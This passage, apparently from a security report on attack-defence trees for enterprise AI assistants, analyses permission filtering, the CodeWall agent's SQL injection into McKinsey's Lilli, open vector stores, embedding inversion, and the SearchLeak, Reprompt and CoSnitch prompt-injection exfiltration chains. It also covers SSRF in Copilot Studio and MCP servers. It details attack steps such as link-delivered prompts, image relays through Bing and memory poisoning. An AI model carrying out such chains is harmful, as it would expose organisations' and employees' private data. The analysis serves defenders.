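Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can filter during the search, including pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) also uses pgvector, with PostgreSQL's row-level security, but describes that combination as filtering after the search. A developer therefore can't tell from the database's name when filtering happens. Developers should test their configuration with a user who is allowed to read very few documents, since filtering after the search removes the most results for that user.

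The opposite design gives every role its own index, containing only what that role may read. Searches are fast and complete, but the store needs a copy of each piece of text for every role that shares it. Zhong and colleagues measured this trade-off on a million rows of Wikipedia text, with simulated permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles. Their baseline was a single shared index that filters after the search, and they held recall at 95%. Their own method, HoneyBee, copies only the pieces for which copying saves the most time.

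| Simulated permissions | Average share a user may read | Storage with an index for each role | Storage with an index for each combination of roles | HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6 times as fast with 1.4× storage |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3 times as fast with 1.9× storage |
| Job functions, up to 3 roles per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× | Over twice as fast with about 3× storage |
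| Job functions, up to 9 roles per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× | Little to gain |

The share of the store that a user may read explains much of this, because stricter permissions make a shared index slower to search. If permissions are unrelated to the topic of a question, a search that needs ten permitted results must look through about 10 / 0.036 ≈ 278 candidates for a user who may read 3.6% of the store, but only about 35 for one who may read 28.5%.

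Han and colleagues made retrieval more efficient still. Their method, VEDA, groups documents with exactly the same permitted roles into blocks, then copies or merges blocks within a storage limit. It first searches the blocks that are entirely open to the user. Any piece from a mixed block must beat those results, so the search can abandon most mixed blocks early. When each query used one role, VEDA was between 9 and 43 times as fast as HoneyBee, depending on the data and the storage limit. For users who may read most of the store, a shared index with a filter remained more efficient.

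These experiments compare the speed and storage use of designs that all enforce the same permissions. They do not test what happens when a developer makes a mistake. Extra copies might make outdated permissions more likely, because the software has to update every copy when someone loses access.

### What a filter can do about prompt injection

A correct filter protects documents even if an attacker completely deceives the model. Arceo and Narsing tried 90 prompts that used tricks such as impersonating a more privileged role. With the filter on, none exposed another tenant's data, because the forbidden text never reached the model. Without it, 62 to 80% did, but that rate is a poor measure of how well the tricks worked, since ordinary questions leaked data at least as often.

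This protection does not cover documents that the user may read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that checking a user's identity before retrieval does not stop instructions planted in such a document. In EchoLeak, for example, Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, and the attacker took what the employee could see. In the two-customer example, an email planted at Ash could not steal Birch's contract, but it might steal all three of Ash's pieces.

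Permissions therefore limit the damage of an injection but don't make it harder. Suppose an employee needs 2,000 of a company's 100,000 documents, but careless sharing has opened another 30,000. An attacker who controls the assistant in that employee's session can reach 32,000 documents, 16 times as many as the employee needs. Correcting the sharing would remove *f4* for the extra documents and reduce the maximum number an injection could take, but the attacker's minimum cost for the injection would stay the same.

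An exclusion rule can protect even documents that the user needs. If the assistant never processes confidential emails, planted text cannot make it reveal them, and the user can still open them by hand. The Copilot Chat fault therefore mattered even though no one read anything without permission. While it lasted, an attacker with a working injection and an exit channel might have obtained confidential emails that the company believed the assistant could not access. The reports on the fault mention no such attack.

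The rule also had gaps by design. According to Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026), it covered labelled files only in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, until an extension due by June 2026, so it did not cover a confidential file on an employee's own computer. In an attack–defence tree, an exclusion rule belongs beside leaf *b*, where the model picks out private data, and the analyst should credit it only for the folders and storage locations where someone has tested it.

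## McKinsey's Lilli: an exposed route to the document store

Retrieval filters and exclusion rules protect only the searches that pass through them, so an outsider who reads the database another way avoids both. In February 2026, the security startup CodeWall found a way to do this with Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant.

McKinsey launched its AI assistant, Lilli, in 2023. McKinsey's staff of more than 40,000 use it to analyse documents and search the firm's research, and send it over 500,000 prompts a month. The Stack quotes a McKinsey executive as saying the firm had put all its knowledge into vector stores, using embedding models from OpenAI.

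CodeWall sells automated security testing. Paul Price, its founder and only employee at the time, asked an AI model to suggest prominent organisations with public rules for reporting security flaws, and McKinsey was among the suggestions. CodeWall's agent started with McKinsey's domain name but no password or inside information, and it worked without human help.

### Twenty-two open interfaces and one flaw

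According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent first found technical documentation that McKinsey had left public. It described more than 200 interfaces for sending requests to Lilli, 22 of which did not require a login.

One of the 22 endpoints saved users' search queries to the database. Each request contained field names and values, such as a "query" field with the value "notice period". Lilli's developers had protected the values with parameterised queries, but the software copied the field names directly into the database command, which made SQL injection possible. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameters do not protect table and column names. Developers usually prevent this by accepting only names from a fixed list.

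The database's error messages repeated the field names, which alerted the agent to the flaw. It then made 15 attempts, learning a little more about the command from each error, until the database returned real data. CodeWall says the agent could read and change the entire production database within two hours. Price told The Stack the model use cost $20.

Lilli had been running for over two years, and McKinsey's own scanners had not found the flaw. CodeWall also tried ZAP, a widely used free scanner, which missed it too. Kiledjian, a security analyst, explains in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* that most testing tools focus on values and neglect field names.

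CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March. CodeWall says McKinsey closed all the open interfaces the next day, took a development system offline and blocked public access to the documentation. It published its findings on 9 March.

### Reachable, read and taken

CodeWall's list of what the agent could reach is long:

| Data | Quantity | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | How many the agent read |
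| Files | 728,000 | Whether it could open them or only see their names |
| Text pieces prepared for retrieval | 3.68 million | Whether they were in the same database |
| User accounts | 57,000 | How much each record contained |
| Model configurations, including system prompts | 95 | Whether McKinsey would have noticed a change |

Kiledjian separates the data an attacker could have reached, the data the agent read, and the data it copied out. CodeWall's account does not distinguish between them. CodeWall published no screenshots or samples, so outsiders cannot tell whether its figures count records the agent retrieved or are totals it looked up. Totals seem much more likely, because reading 46.5 million messages in two hours would have meant retrieving about 6,500 a second, and CodeWall says it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws.

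McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or anyone else. The statement does not cover McKinsey's own research or its employees' data. CodeWall reports that the agent retrieved some employee data, including search histories, by combining the injection with a second flaw.

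Both accounts can therefore be true. An attacker might have been able to reach millions of messages about clients even though CodeWall's agent read none of them. A finding of "no evidence" also depends on how much the database recorded about earlier requests, which McKinsey has not described.

The accounts conflict more directly about the files. CodeWall says the database held download addresses for them, but in the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey says the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". Even if that is right, their contents may still have been exposed, because a retrieval system works from copied pieces of text, and someone who can read those pieces has little need for the original files.

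The reported number of pieces is plausible. McKinsey has said Lilli covers more than 200,000 documents, which would make about 18 pieces per document. However, CodeWall lists the pieces under a heading about what it found beyond the database, so the agent may have reached them by another path.

An attack tree should base its estimate of the worst possible damage on all the reachable data, since a thief would not stop after confirming the flaw. But copying that data would take time. At a hypothetical rate of ten records a second, copying 3.68 million text pieces would take a little over four days, and copying 46.5 million messages would take about 54 days. A company that notices unusual traffic within a day could therefore lose far less than the full amount.

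### The subtree, with and without a flaw to find

In the company assistant's tree, the exposed store has two leaves: the outsider finds the address (*g*), and the store returns documents without proper authentication (*h*). Lilli's database did not answer strangers directly, so the attacker needed an extra step:

- Read Lilli's database (sequential AND)
  - Find an interface that requires no login
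  - Find a flaw in it that passes commands to the database
  - Read the database through the flaw

If anyone can query the store directly, the attacker doesn't need the middle leaf. CodeWall's agent found such a case two weeks later at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), one of McKinsey's main competitors. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes an interface that accepted database queries from anyone and returned the results. The warehouse mostly held data on employment, pay and consumer spending rather than documents for an assistant, but the attack path would be the same for a document store.

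Sears, an American retailer, had a similar exposure. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases with no password. They held 3.7 million transcripts of conversations with the company's AI chatbots and voice agents, and 1.4 million audio recordings.

At Bain, a third consulting firm, the agent needed a login but found one in a file that the website sent to every visitor. It then used a database flaw, as it had at McKinsey. The exposed-store branch can therefore have at least three children:

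- Read the document database from outside (OR)
  - Open outright, as at BCG and Sears (sequential AND)
    - Find the address
    - Read the data
  - Open interface with a flaw, as at McKinsey (sequential AND)
    - Find the interface
    - Find the flaw
    - Read the data
  - Published password, as at Bain (sequential AND)
    - Find the password
    - Find a flaw behind the login
    - Read the data

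The extra leaf protects a company only if flaws are rare, and each open interface gives the attacker another chance to find one. Suppose each interface has an independent 5% chance of containing a usable flaw. The attacker's chance then rises from 5% with one open interface to about 68% (1 − 0.95²²) with 22.

Requiring a login on every interface would remove the path that CodeWall's agent used. Hiding the documentation is a weaker defense, because an attacker may discover the interfaces in other ways. Limiting the database account's permissions would also have helped. The interface only had to save search queries, but CodeWall reports that the injection gave access to the whole production database. If the account could only have added rows to the table of searches, the same flaw would have exposed very little.

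### A path that never goes through the model

CodeWall's agent sent requests to ordinary software, which passed them to an ordinary database, so the agent never had to manipulate Lilli's model. D'Angelo therefore classes the case as an application security failure rather than a jailbreak, in which someone uses prompts to get a model to break its rules.

Protections against prompt injection therefore have no effect on this path. A classifier for planted text would have had nothing to examine, and the database would have been just as readable even if the model had resisted every injection. The path also needs no separate exit channel, because the data comes back in the reply to the attacker's own request.

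CodeWall says its agent could have changed Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives with every question. An attacker could have told the model to put confidential details into its answers, in the hope that consultants would copy them into documents for outsiders. CodeWall also says such a change leaves no trace in the logs, but Kiledjian considers this too absolute because some companies log changes to their databases.

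A vector store that strangers can modify creates a similar opening. UpGuard (2025), a security company, showed this by replacing correct documents with misleading ones in its own installation of Chroma, an open-source vector store. In the company assistant's tree, an attacker with write access to the store can also achieve leaf *a*, getting their text into the model's input, without sending an email or getting past a mail filter.

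### What the $20 leaves out

The $20 covered one successful run of an existing agent, but not Price's work in building it or the cost of runs against targets where it found nothing. CodeWall has since raised $4 million. It now runs several specialised agents that share their findings, according to SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents*.

If an agent costs *D* to develop, the attacker uses it on *N* targets, each run costs *r* and a share *p* of the runs succeed, the average cost of a success is

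(*D* / *N* + *r*) / *p*.

Suppose development costs $200,000, the attacker tries 1,000 targets at $20 each, and one run in ten succeeds. All of these figures except the $20 are invented. Development adds $200 per target, so each success costs ($200 + $20) / 0.1 = $2,200, or 110 times the $20 model bill for one run. An attacker who already has the agent has no development cost and pays $200 per success.

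Nobody outside CodeWall knows how often its agent succeeds. The company reported serious flaws at all three consulting firms, but it chose BCG and Bain because it expected them to have the same problems as McKinsey, and a security vendor has little reason to publicise its failures. The agent may also be getting faster. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports that the agent learns from each engagement and got into Bain's system within 18 minutes.

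Legal risk is another missing cost. Price told The Stack that CodeWall considered McKinsey's disclosure policy to be permission to test. Kiledjian notes that neither CodeWall nor independent reporting has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's production system. A criminal would have no such defence. If each attempt carried a 1% chance of a $100,000 penalty, the average penalty would be $1,000 per attempt, or 50 times the model bill. In Buldas and colleagues' formula, penalties would then matter far more than the attacker's direct costs.

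Kiledjian also questions the two-hour figure, because extracting data through a blind injection is usually slow, and finds too little technical detail to support the claim of full access after 15 attempts. The two hours and $20 may therefore cover only confirming the flaw, not copying the data. Copying would take longer but might add little to the cost, because an ordinary script can repeat a request once the agent has worked out how to write it.

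Even with these omissions, the case is a good reason to lower the estimated cost of the leaf "find a flaw in the interface". CodeWall says a conventional security test can take weeks to plan and carry out. For an attacker who already has a capable agent, tens or hundreds of dollars per target is now a more reasonable estimate than several weeks of a specialist's wages. The attacker also needs less skill, so a low-capability attacker becomes a better fit in MATRA's table.

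This saving is harder for defenders to reverse than the one in EchoLeak, where one fix by Microsoft protected every customer. CodeWall's agent found a different weakness at each firm, so McKinsey's fix did not protect BCG or Bain.

The analyst should count failed targets only once. If the leaf has a separate likelihood, the failures should lower that likelihood, and the leaf's cost should be that of a single attempt. This matters most when the attacker wants one particular company's data, because more runs will not help if that company has no flaw for the agent to find.

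### How common open stores are

Internet scans give some idea of how often companies leave out the login altogether. In November 2024, Trend Micro found about 240 Chroma servers running openly on the internet and more than 70 open servers of Weaviate, another vector store. Later scans found more:

| Date | Scan by | Software | Reachable | Open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Trend Micro | Chroma | Not clearly stated | About 240 |
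| April 2025 | UpGuard | Chroma | 1,170 | 406 returned data |
| September–December 2025 | TrendAI | Chroma | 2,500 | Not stated |

FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* reports the newest count, 2,500 reachable servers, from Trend Micro's AI security business, TrendAI. Some of these servers may require a password, so the count doesn't show how many stores were open. If about 35% returned data, as in UpGuard's scan, roughly 870 would have been open. The scans may also have used different methods, so the table is better evidence that exposure is growing than of how fast.

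Most of the open stores in UpGuard's scan held experiments with little unique data. Some held real material, including customer support chat logs and personal information about people who make designs for the software company Canva. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes a worse case, an open store running Qdrant with more than a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining.

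Counts of AI software in general are much higher. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) reports more than 294,000 internet addresses that expose at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Many of these tools run models and do not store documents. One is Ollama, which runs language models on the user's own computer. The Stack's *10,000 Ollama servers publicly exposed* reports that Trend Micro found over 3,000 Ollama servers without a login in November 2024 and more than 10,000 in the first half of 2025. An outsider can use or delete the models on such a server and read their system prompts, but may not find any company documents there.

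These counts don't give the probability that a particular company's store is open, because nobody knows how many stores there are in total. They also cover only the first child of the branch. A scanner that looks for open vector stores does not find a database behind a flawed interface, so it would have missed Lilli. A company can learn more about its own risk by trying to reach its stores and interfaces from outside without a login.

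Insecure defaults explain part of the problem. According to Chroma's documentation, the software does not require authentication unless the owner turns it on. UpGuard notes that Elasticsearch, an older search database, once had the same default, which its developers later changed because of frequent leaks.

Turning on authentication is not always enough either. Milvus, another vector store, offered its full set of commands on a second network port that required no login. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26190* rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, and newer versions fix it. Tonglet (2026) found in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* that one version of the Chroma server could load a model chosen by the attacker before it checked permissions, which let an outsider run code on the machine.

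### Recovering text from embeddings

Open vector stores usually return the text itself, because they keep it next to the embeddings. Some developers store only the embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, and keep the text elsewhere. An attacker can still often turn the numbers back into approximate text.

The attacker starts with a guess, converts it with the same embedding model and compares the result with the stolen list. Suppose the original sentence is "Cleaning contract: 30 days' notice". A first guess of "agreement with the cleaners" might have a similarity of 0.85, and a second guess of "cleaning contract, one month's notice" might reach 0.96 (both figures are invented). A program trained for the task keeps correcting the wording to bring the two lists closer. The method works because search needs embeddings that keep different meanings apart, so few sensible sentences have embeddings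 very close to any one list.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word from their embeddings. It also recovered patients' full names from clinical notes. Longer passages were harder to recover exactly, and the pieces in a document store are often longer than 32 tokens, so a thief would typically get a close paraphrase with some details wrong. That may be enough to reveal a planned merger but not its exact price.

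The attacker also needs access to the embedding model, which is easy to get if the company uses a commercial one, as McKinsey did. An attack tree for a store without text therefore needs one more leaf, "recover the text", which takes modest effort and is less likely to succeed as the pieces get longer. The same leaf applies to deleted documents whose embeddings are still in the store.

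## SearchLeak: server-side request forgery in the chain

CodeWall's agent reached McKinsey's data through an ordinary web flaw, without needing the model. SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined two ordinary web flaws with a prompt injection and needed all three to work. It used one of the web flaws, server-side request forgery (SSRF), to send the data out.

The security company Varonis published the attack on 15 June 2026. Microsoft had already listed it on 4 June as CVE-2026-42824. According to *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft had fully fixed the problem on its own servers and nobody had exploited it. The Hacker News describes Varonis' work as a proof of concept, not an observed attack.

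### From the link to the attacker's server

The attack began in Copilot's enterprise search, which finds emails, meetings and files that the signed-in employee has permission to read. A web link to this search can include a question. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot treated the question's text as instructions and acted on it as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore direct Copilot in an employee's session if the employee clicked the attacker's link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so phishing filters were unlikely to flag it.

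Copilot searched the mailbox as instructed and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included an email's title. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned image code into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran.

As in EchoLeak, the page could load images only from a list of approved sites. The list included Microsoft's search engine Bing but not the attacker's server. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from any address it receives. The browser sent Bing an address on the attacker's server with the stolen text in it, and Bing's server requested that address. The list restricts only the browser's requests, so it did not block Bing's request.

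- Goal: obtain private data from an employee's Copilot session (sequential AND)
  - Step 1: the employee clicks the attacker's link while signed in
  - Step 2: Copilot follows the text in the link as a prompt
  - Step 3: Copilot finds private data and puts it into an image address
  - Step 4: the browser requests the image before the safeguard cleans the answer
  - Step 5: Bing's image service fetches the attacker's address

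In the company assistant's tree, the click that puts the attacker's text into the model's input is leaf *a*, steps 2 and 3 are leaf *b*, and the last two steps are leaf *d*, the automatically loaded image.

SearchLeak was harder to carry out than EchoLeak because it required a click, but it let the attacker choose what to search for. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to wait for an employee to ask a matching question and could take only what was in the model's input at that moment. The Hacker News points to one-time login codes and password-reset links as possible targets. These are often valid for only a few minutes, but a program that read them from the attacker's server as they arrived could use them to take over the employee's other accounts. The theft could therefore be a step in a larger attack tree.

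Training a model to distrust outside content would probably do little against step 2, because the attacker's text arrived where the employee's own question belongs, not in an email or web page that the model could treat with suspicion. Ordinary code can block this step, for instance by showing the text and waiting for the employee to submit it, although some employees would submit it anyway.

### Three flaws that are harmless apart

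Each flaw achieves very little alone:

| Flaw | What an attacker gains from it alone |
|---|---|
| Copilot follows the text in a link | Copilot shows the employee some of their own emails |
| The browser loads images before the safeguard runs | Nothing, without a way to put an image into the answer |
| Bing fetches any image address | Bing visits a server that the attacker already owns |

The attack needs all three parts. Without the Bing relay, the browser blocks the request to the attacker's server. If the safeguard runs in time, the image never loads. Without the link, the attacker has no control over Copilot and cannot get private data into the address.

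Suppose a security team rates each flaw from 0 to 10 by the harm it does alone and repairs anything rated 4 or higher. It might rate the three flaws 3, 2 and 2 (invented figures) and repair none of them. Using the highest rating or the sum would not solve the problem, because neither would change if the flaws were in three unrelated products, where they could never combine. The flaws are dangerous together because each supplies what the next one needs, and a list of ratings leaves that out.

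The same difficulty arose with the factory robot, where planting the bomb did no damage without the forced entry. An analyst should therefore assign damage to the root and cost and likelihood to the leaves. The tree also has to cover more than one product, because a team that reviewed only Copilot could easily have left out Bing, whose image search was working as intended.

Microsoft gave the whole chain one vulnerability identifier and classified it as command injection, which describes step 2. Microsoft's description mentions neither the image nor Bing, so an analyst searching the public catalogue for SSRF flaws would not find SearchLeak under that category.

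The link is necessary only for this particular chain. An attacker might instead get instructions to Copilot by email, as Aim did, and still use the early image and Bing to get the data out. In a fuller tree, the link is one child of an OR node, so fixing it alone would leave the exfiltration path open to other injections.

### One judgement about a click

Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical", the top level of its own severity scale, but gave it a medium CVSS score of 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it a high CVSS score of 7.5.

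Microsoft and NVD agreed on seven of the eight basic CVSS ratings for the flaw, but disagreed about whether the attack needs any action by a user. Microsoft said it does, while NVD said it doesn't, explaining "User Interaction not identified" in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/18/2026* (2026).

Varonis' account supports Microsoft, because nothing happens until the employee clicks. NVD's analysts probably could not have known this at first. The change log in CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) dates their score to 8 June, a week before Varonis published, when the one-sentence public description did not mention a click. They had not changed the rating by 18 June, three days after publication. The same explanation appears for six of the 40 Microsoft flaws in that day's comparison, so an analyst who sees "no user interaction" in NVD should check whether anyone has established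 it.

NVD's judgement amounts to removing step 1 from the attack tree, or setting its probability to 1. If one employee in ten clicks the link and every other step always works, the chance of stealing a particular employee's data is 10% if the attack requires a click and 100% if it doesn't. The CVSS score changes much less, because requiring a user action lowers its exploitability part only from 3.9 to 2.8. An analyst who used the scores as likelihoods would conclude that requiring a click makes the attack about a quarter less likely to succeed, when in this example it makes success one-tenth as likely.

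How much protection the click provides also depends on the target. It is a real obstacle if the attacker wants the finance director's mailbox. If any mailbox in the company will do, the attacker can send the link to 50 employees, and at least one is almost certain to click (about 99.5%, assuming they decide independently).

The disagreement also distorts comparisons. NVD gave SearchLeak the same score as EchoLeak, although only SearchLeak needs a click. Microsoft scored SearchLeak 2.8 points lower than EchoLeak, partly because of other judgements, such as scope.

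### SSRF as the way in

In SearchLeak, the attacker first got Copilot to find the data, and Bing's request then exfiltrated it. In the more familiar use of SSRF, the forged request reaches an internal system and the response contains the data.

Tenable, another security company, found a server-side request forgery flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom chatbots. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft announced a complete fix in August 2024 and that the flaw, CVE-2024-38206, had a severity score of 8.5. An attacker needed a login to exploit it.

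A Copilot Studio chatbot can send a web request when a user types a chosen phrase. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes aiming this request at the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud server gets information about itself, including temporary credentials. Microsoft blocked direct requests to that address, but the block failed when an outside server redirected the request there. The response appeared in the chat and included an access token for the server's identity.

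The researchers used the token to find an internal database and the master keys to read and change it. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's network, but Copilot's requests came from that network.

- Goal: read an internal database through Copilot Studio (sequential AND)
  - Log in and build a chatbot that sends a web request
  - Get the request past the block on internal addresses
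  - Obtain a token from the metadata service
  - Use the token to obtain the database's keys
  - Read the database from inside the trusted network

The first two steps correspond to leaf *i* in the company assistant's tree, which is control over the request's address, and the other three correspond to leaf *j*. The path needs no prompt injection or image, because the chatbot's builder sends the request and receives the response in the chat. Tenable saw no other customer's data that was immediately accessible, but several customers shared the infrastructure. The case is therefore good evidence for the entry route but weaker evidence for how much data an attacker could have taken.

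### The same flaw in agents' tool servers

Many agents now use tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard launched in November 2024. A tool that fetches web pages or contacts a cloud service can have the same weakness as Copilot Studio.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-26118* (2026) records an SSRF flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server that lets an authorised attacker gain further privileges. According to Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026), the attacker gets the server to reveal its identity token and can then open storage accounts or databases as if they were the server. The damage depends on that identity's permissions, and Blueinfy notes that such identities often have more than they need.

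The attacker may not have to contact the tool server. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) describes a flaw in a server that converts web pages to plain text. A crafted prompt can make the server's tools request addresses the attacker chooses and read the responses. Planted text would achieve leaf *i* this way, through *a* and *b*. The response goes back to the agent, so an outsider still needs an exit channel, while an employee who typed the prompt would read the response on the screen.

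This matters for a dispute about MarkItDown, a Microsoft tool server that also converts documents to text. The security company BlueRock found that the server could be used to reach cloud credentials. Microsoft replied that the scenario did not create significant risk, because a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way it wasn't designed for (Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*). That answer is reasonable if a trusted person chooses every address. It is much less convincing for an agent that reads strangers' emails, because the model chooses the address and planted text can influence the choice.

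### How common the flaw is

BlueRock scanned more than 7,000 public MCP servers in early 2026, and *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) reports that 36.7% had a server-side request forgery flaw. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP servers, cites an industry estimate that up to 30% of tested servers have it.

Live testing suggests a lower figure. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers on the internet in July 2026 and found 68 reportable flaws, including SQL injection and SSRF aimed at metadata services. Even if all 68 had been SSRF flaws on different servers, only 16% of the servers would have had one. The difference may partly reflect definitions, since a server can lack a check on addresses without giving an attacker anything useful to reach. Live tests can also miss flaws.

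Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, give another reason to distrust automated counts. Their AI agent flagged 17,558 possible flaws of all kinds in the code of about 19,000 MCP projects. They put a random sample of 2,287 through further checks, including one by a second AI agent and then a manual review, and confirmed 93 (4.1%) as exploitable. Four types of flaw other than SSRF made up 75% of the 93, so at most about 23 were SSRF. The second agent may have discarded some real flaws before the manual review, so the true share of exploitable flaws could be higher.

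For a tool server that nobody has tested, an analyst might therefore use a range from a few per cent to about a third. A separate leaf should cover whether the server can reach anything valuable. Suppose 15% of servers have a usable flaw and 40% of those can obtain a useful credential (both figures are invented). Each server then has a 6% chance of having a complete path, and a company with ten independent servers has about a 46% chance that at least one does.

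Reaching the server may take the attacker almost no effort. Among the 414 servers in *Exposed by Design*, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. Some of these may have required another kind of credential, so the share open to everyone may be lower.

### Defences for each position

A defence against SSRF as the way in may do nothing against SSRF as the way out:

| Defence | SSRF as the way in | SSRF as the way out |
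|---|---|---|
| List of permitted addresses | Closes it if the list excludes sensitive internal services and the check covers redirects | Closes it if no permitted service relays data to other addresses |
| Block on internal addresses | Closes it if the check covers the final address | No effect |
| Separate network and identity for the fetching tool | The request may still go out but obtains little | No effect |

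A list of permitted addresses is the only one of the three that can close both positions. It suits a tool with a narrow job, which has little reason to contact the rest of the internet. One example is mcp-atlassian, an MCP server that connects agents to a company's Atlassian software and had an SSRF flaw with a score of 8.2. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes how anyone on the same local network could combine that flaw with a second one to run code on the machine without logging in. Bishop Fox reports that version 0.17.0 added a list of permitted domains.

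An assistant that reads arbitrary web pages cannot be limited to a short list of permitted sites, and neither can Bing's image search. In SearchLeak, the defence therefore had to be on the Copilot page, which did have such a list, but the list included Bing, which would contact any address. Varonis recommends checking every permitted site for services that fetch addresses supplied by users. It also recommends sanitising the answer as it appears on the screen, which would have stopped the image from loading and blocked this route for stealing data without removing Bing from the list.

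Blocking internal addresses would not have stopped SearchLeak, because Bing sent its request to an ordinary public server. As a defence against entry, such a block depends on when the software checks the address. Microsoft's block in Copilot Studio failed on a redirect, and *MCP-38* warns of domain names that point to a harmless address during the check and an internal one afterwards. Oliveira and Fiser say network firewall rules and intrusion prevention systems, which block suspicious traffic, can prevent SSRF. SentinelOne advises owners of the Azure MCP Server to restrict its outgoing traffic.

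Giving the fetching tool a separate network identity limits the damage when the other checks fail. The tool runs in its own part of the network, under an account with few permissions, and internal services treat it as untrusted. In Copilot Studio, the token gave access to too much, and the database accepted connections from too large a network. Fixing either problem would have blocked Tenable's attack path, even if the redirect still worked. The newer version of Amazon's metadata service also resists SSRF better, but Petri reports that most Amazon cloud servers still rely on the older one.

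None of this makes exfiltration harder, because a tool with no internal access can still send stolen text to a public address if the model already has the text.

### Leaves that return after repairs

SearchLeak was one of three similar attacks on Copilot that Varonis disclosed in 2026. The other two, Reprompt and CoSnitch, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 14 January that Microsoft had fixed Reprompt. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on 18 August.

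| Attack | How the attacker's text ran | How the data left |
|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | A click on a link ran the text at once | Copilot's tool for reading web pages |
| SearchLeak | A click on a link ran the text at once | An image, relayed by Bing |
| CoSnitch | A click on a link with an extra setting ran the text | Copilot's tool for reading web pages |

Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch all deliver a prompt through a link. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) stated that business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected, but Varonis later found the same entry point in their enterprise search. In CoSnitch, the text in the link only filled in the question box, but an undocumented setting in the link removed the need for the user to press Enter.

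The exfiltration routes also recur. In Reprompt, a safeguard removed private data from the first web request but not from a repeated one. CoSnitch used the same web-reading tool to send out the contents of connected email accounts. SearchLeak's image and relay closely resemble EchoLeak's, but the relay is Bing instead of Teams.

According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the company reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Reprompt became public, so Microsoft knew of an unfixed weakness for some eight months. The history is therefore more than Microsoft repairing these leaves and attackers reopening them. The tree should still treat "Copilot runs text from a link" as an OR node with several children. Repairing one child should lower the node's estimated likelihood, but the node should stay in the tree.

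Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) gives CoSnitch a score of 8.8, against Microsoft's 6.5 for SearchLeak. The two have identical exploitability ratings, including the required click, so the scores differ only because of the consequences. One consequence of CoSnitch was that a web page summarised by Copilot could add the attacker's instructions to Copilot's permanent memory, where they would survive a password change. In an attack tree, leaf *a* would then stay achieved in every later session until the user deleted the memory entry.

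Finding the flaw was also unusually easy. Researchers at Varonis asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically, then asked about each reason it gave. One of its answers included the undocumented setting. Most of the effort behind EchoLeak went into this kind of research, which could become much easier when an assistant explains its own workings.

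## A healthcare assistant scored with CVSS

In the earlier cases, each CVSS score rated one flaw or one finished attack. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) score the leaves of attack–defence trees with the exploitability part of CVSS, then combine those scores into one for each attack path. They apply the method to a healthcare assistant that exists only as a design, because the method is meant to work before there is a finished system to test.

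Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. Software called an orchestrator plans and coordinates each task. It fetches health records from the hospital's platform, calls outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases, and passes the material to an LLM. Nagaraja and Bahsi draw one attack tree for each of three goals an attacker might have: altering medical care, leaking patients' records, and cutting off access to the records.

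### Preconditions, execution and impact

Every attack path in these trees has two stages, a precondition and execution, joined by a sequential AND. The precondition is something that must go wrong before the attack is possible, such as a thief getting into a clinician's account. Execution is the attack itself, such as typing a harmful prompt. The impact, which is the harm to the hospital or its patients, belongs to the root.

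The same split applies to defences. A stronger login makes the precondition harder to meet, a check on prompts makes execution harder, and a limit on which records the assistant can read reduces the impact.

The leakage tree has these branches:

- Goal: leak patients' records (OR)
  - Compromise a user's session (OR)
    - Intercept the traffic between the user and the web application
    - Extract earlier context by prompt injection
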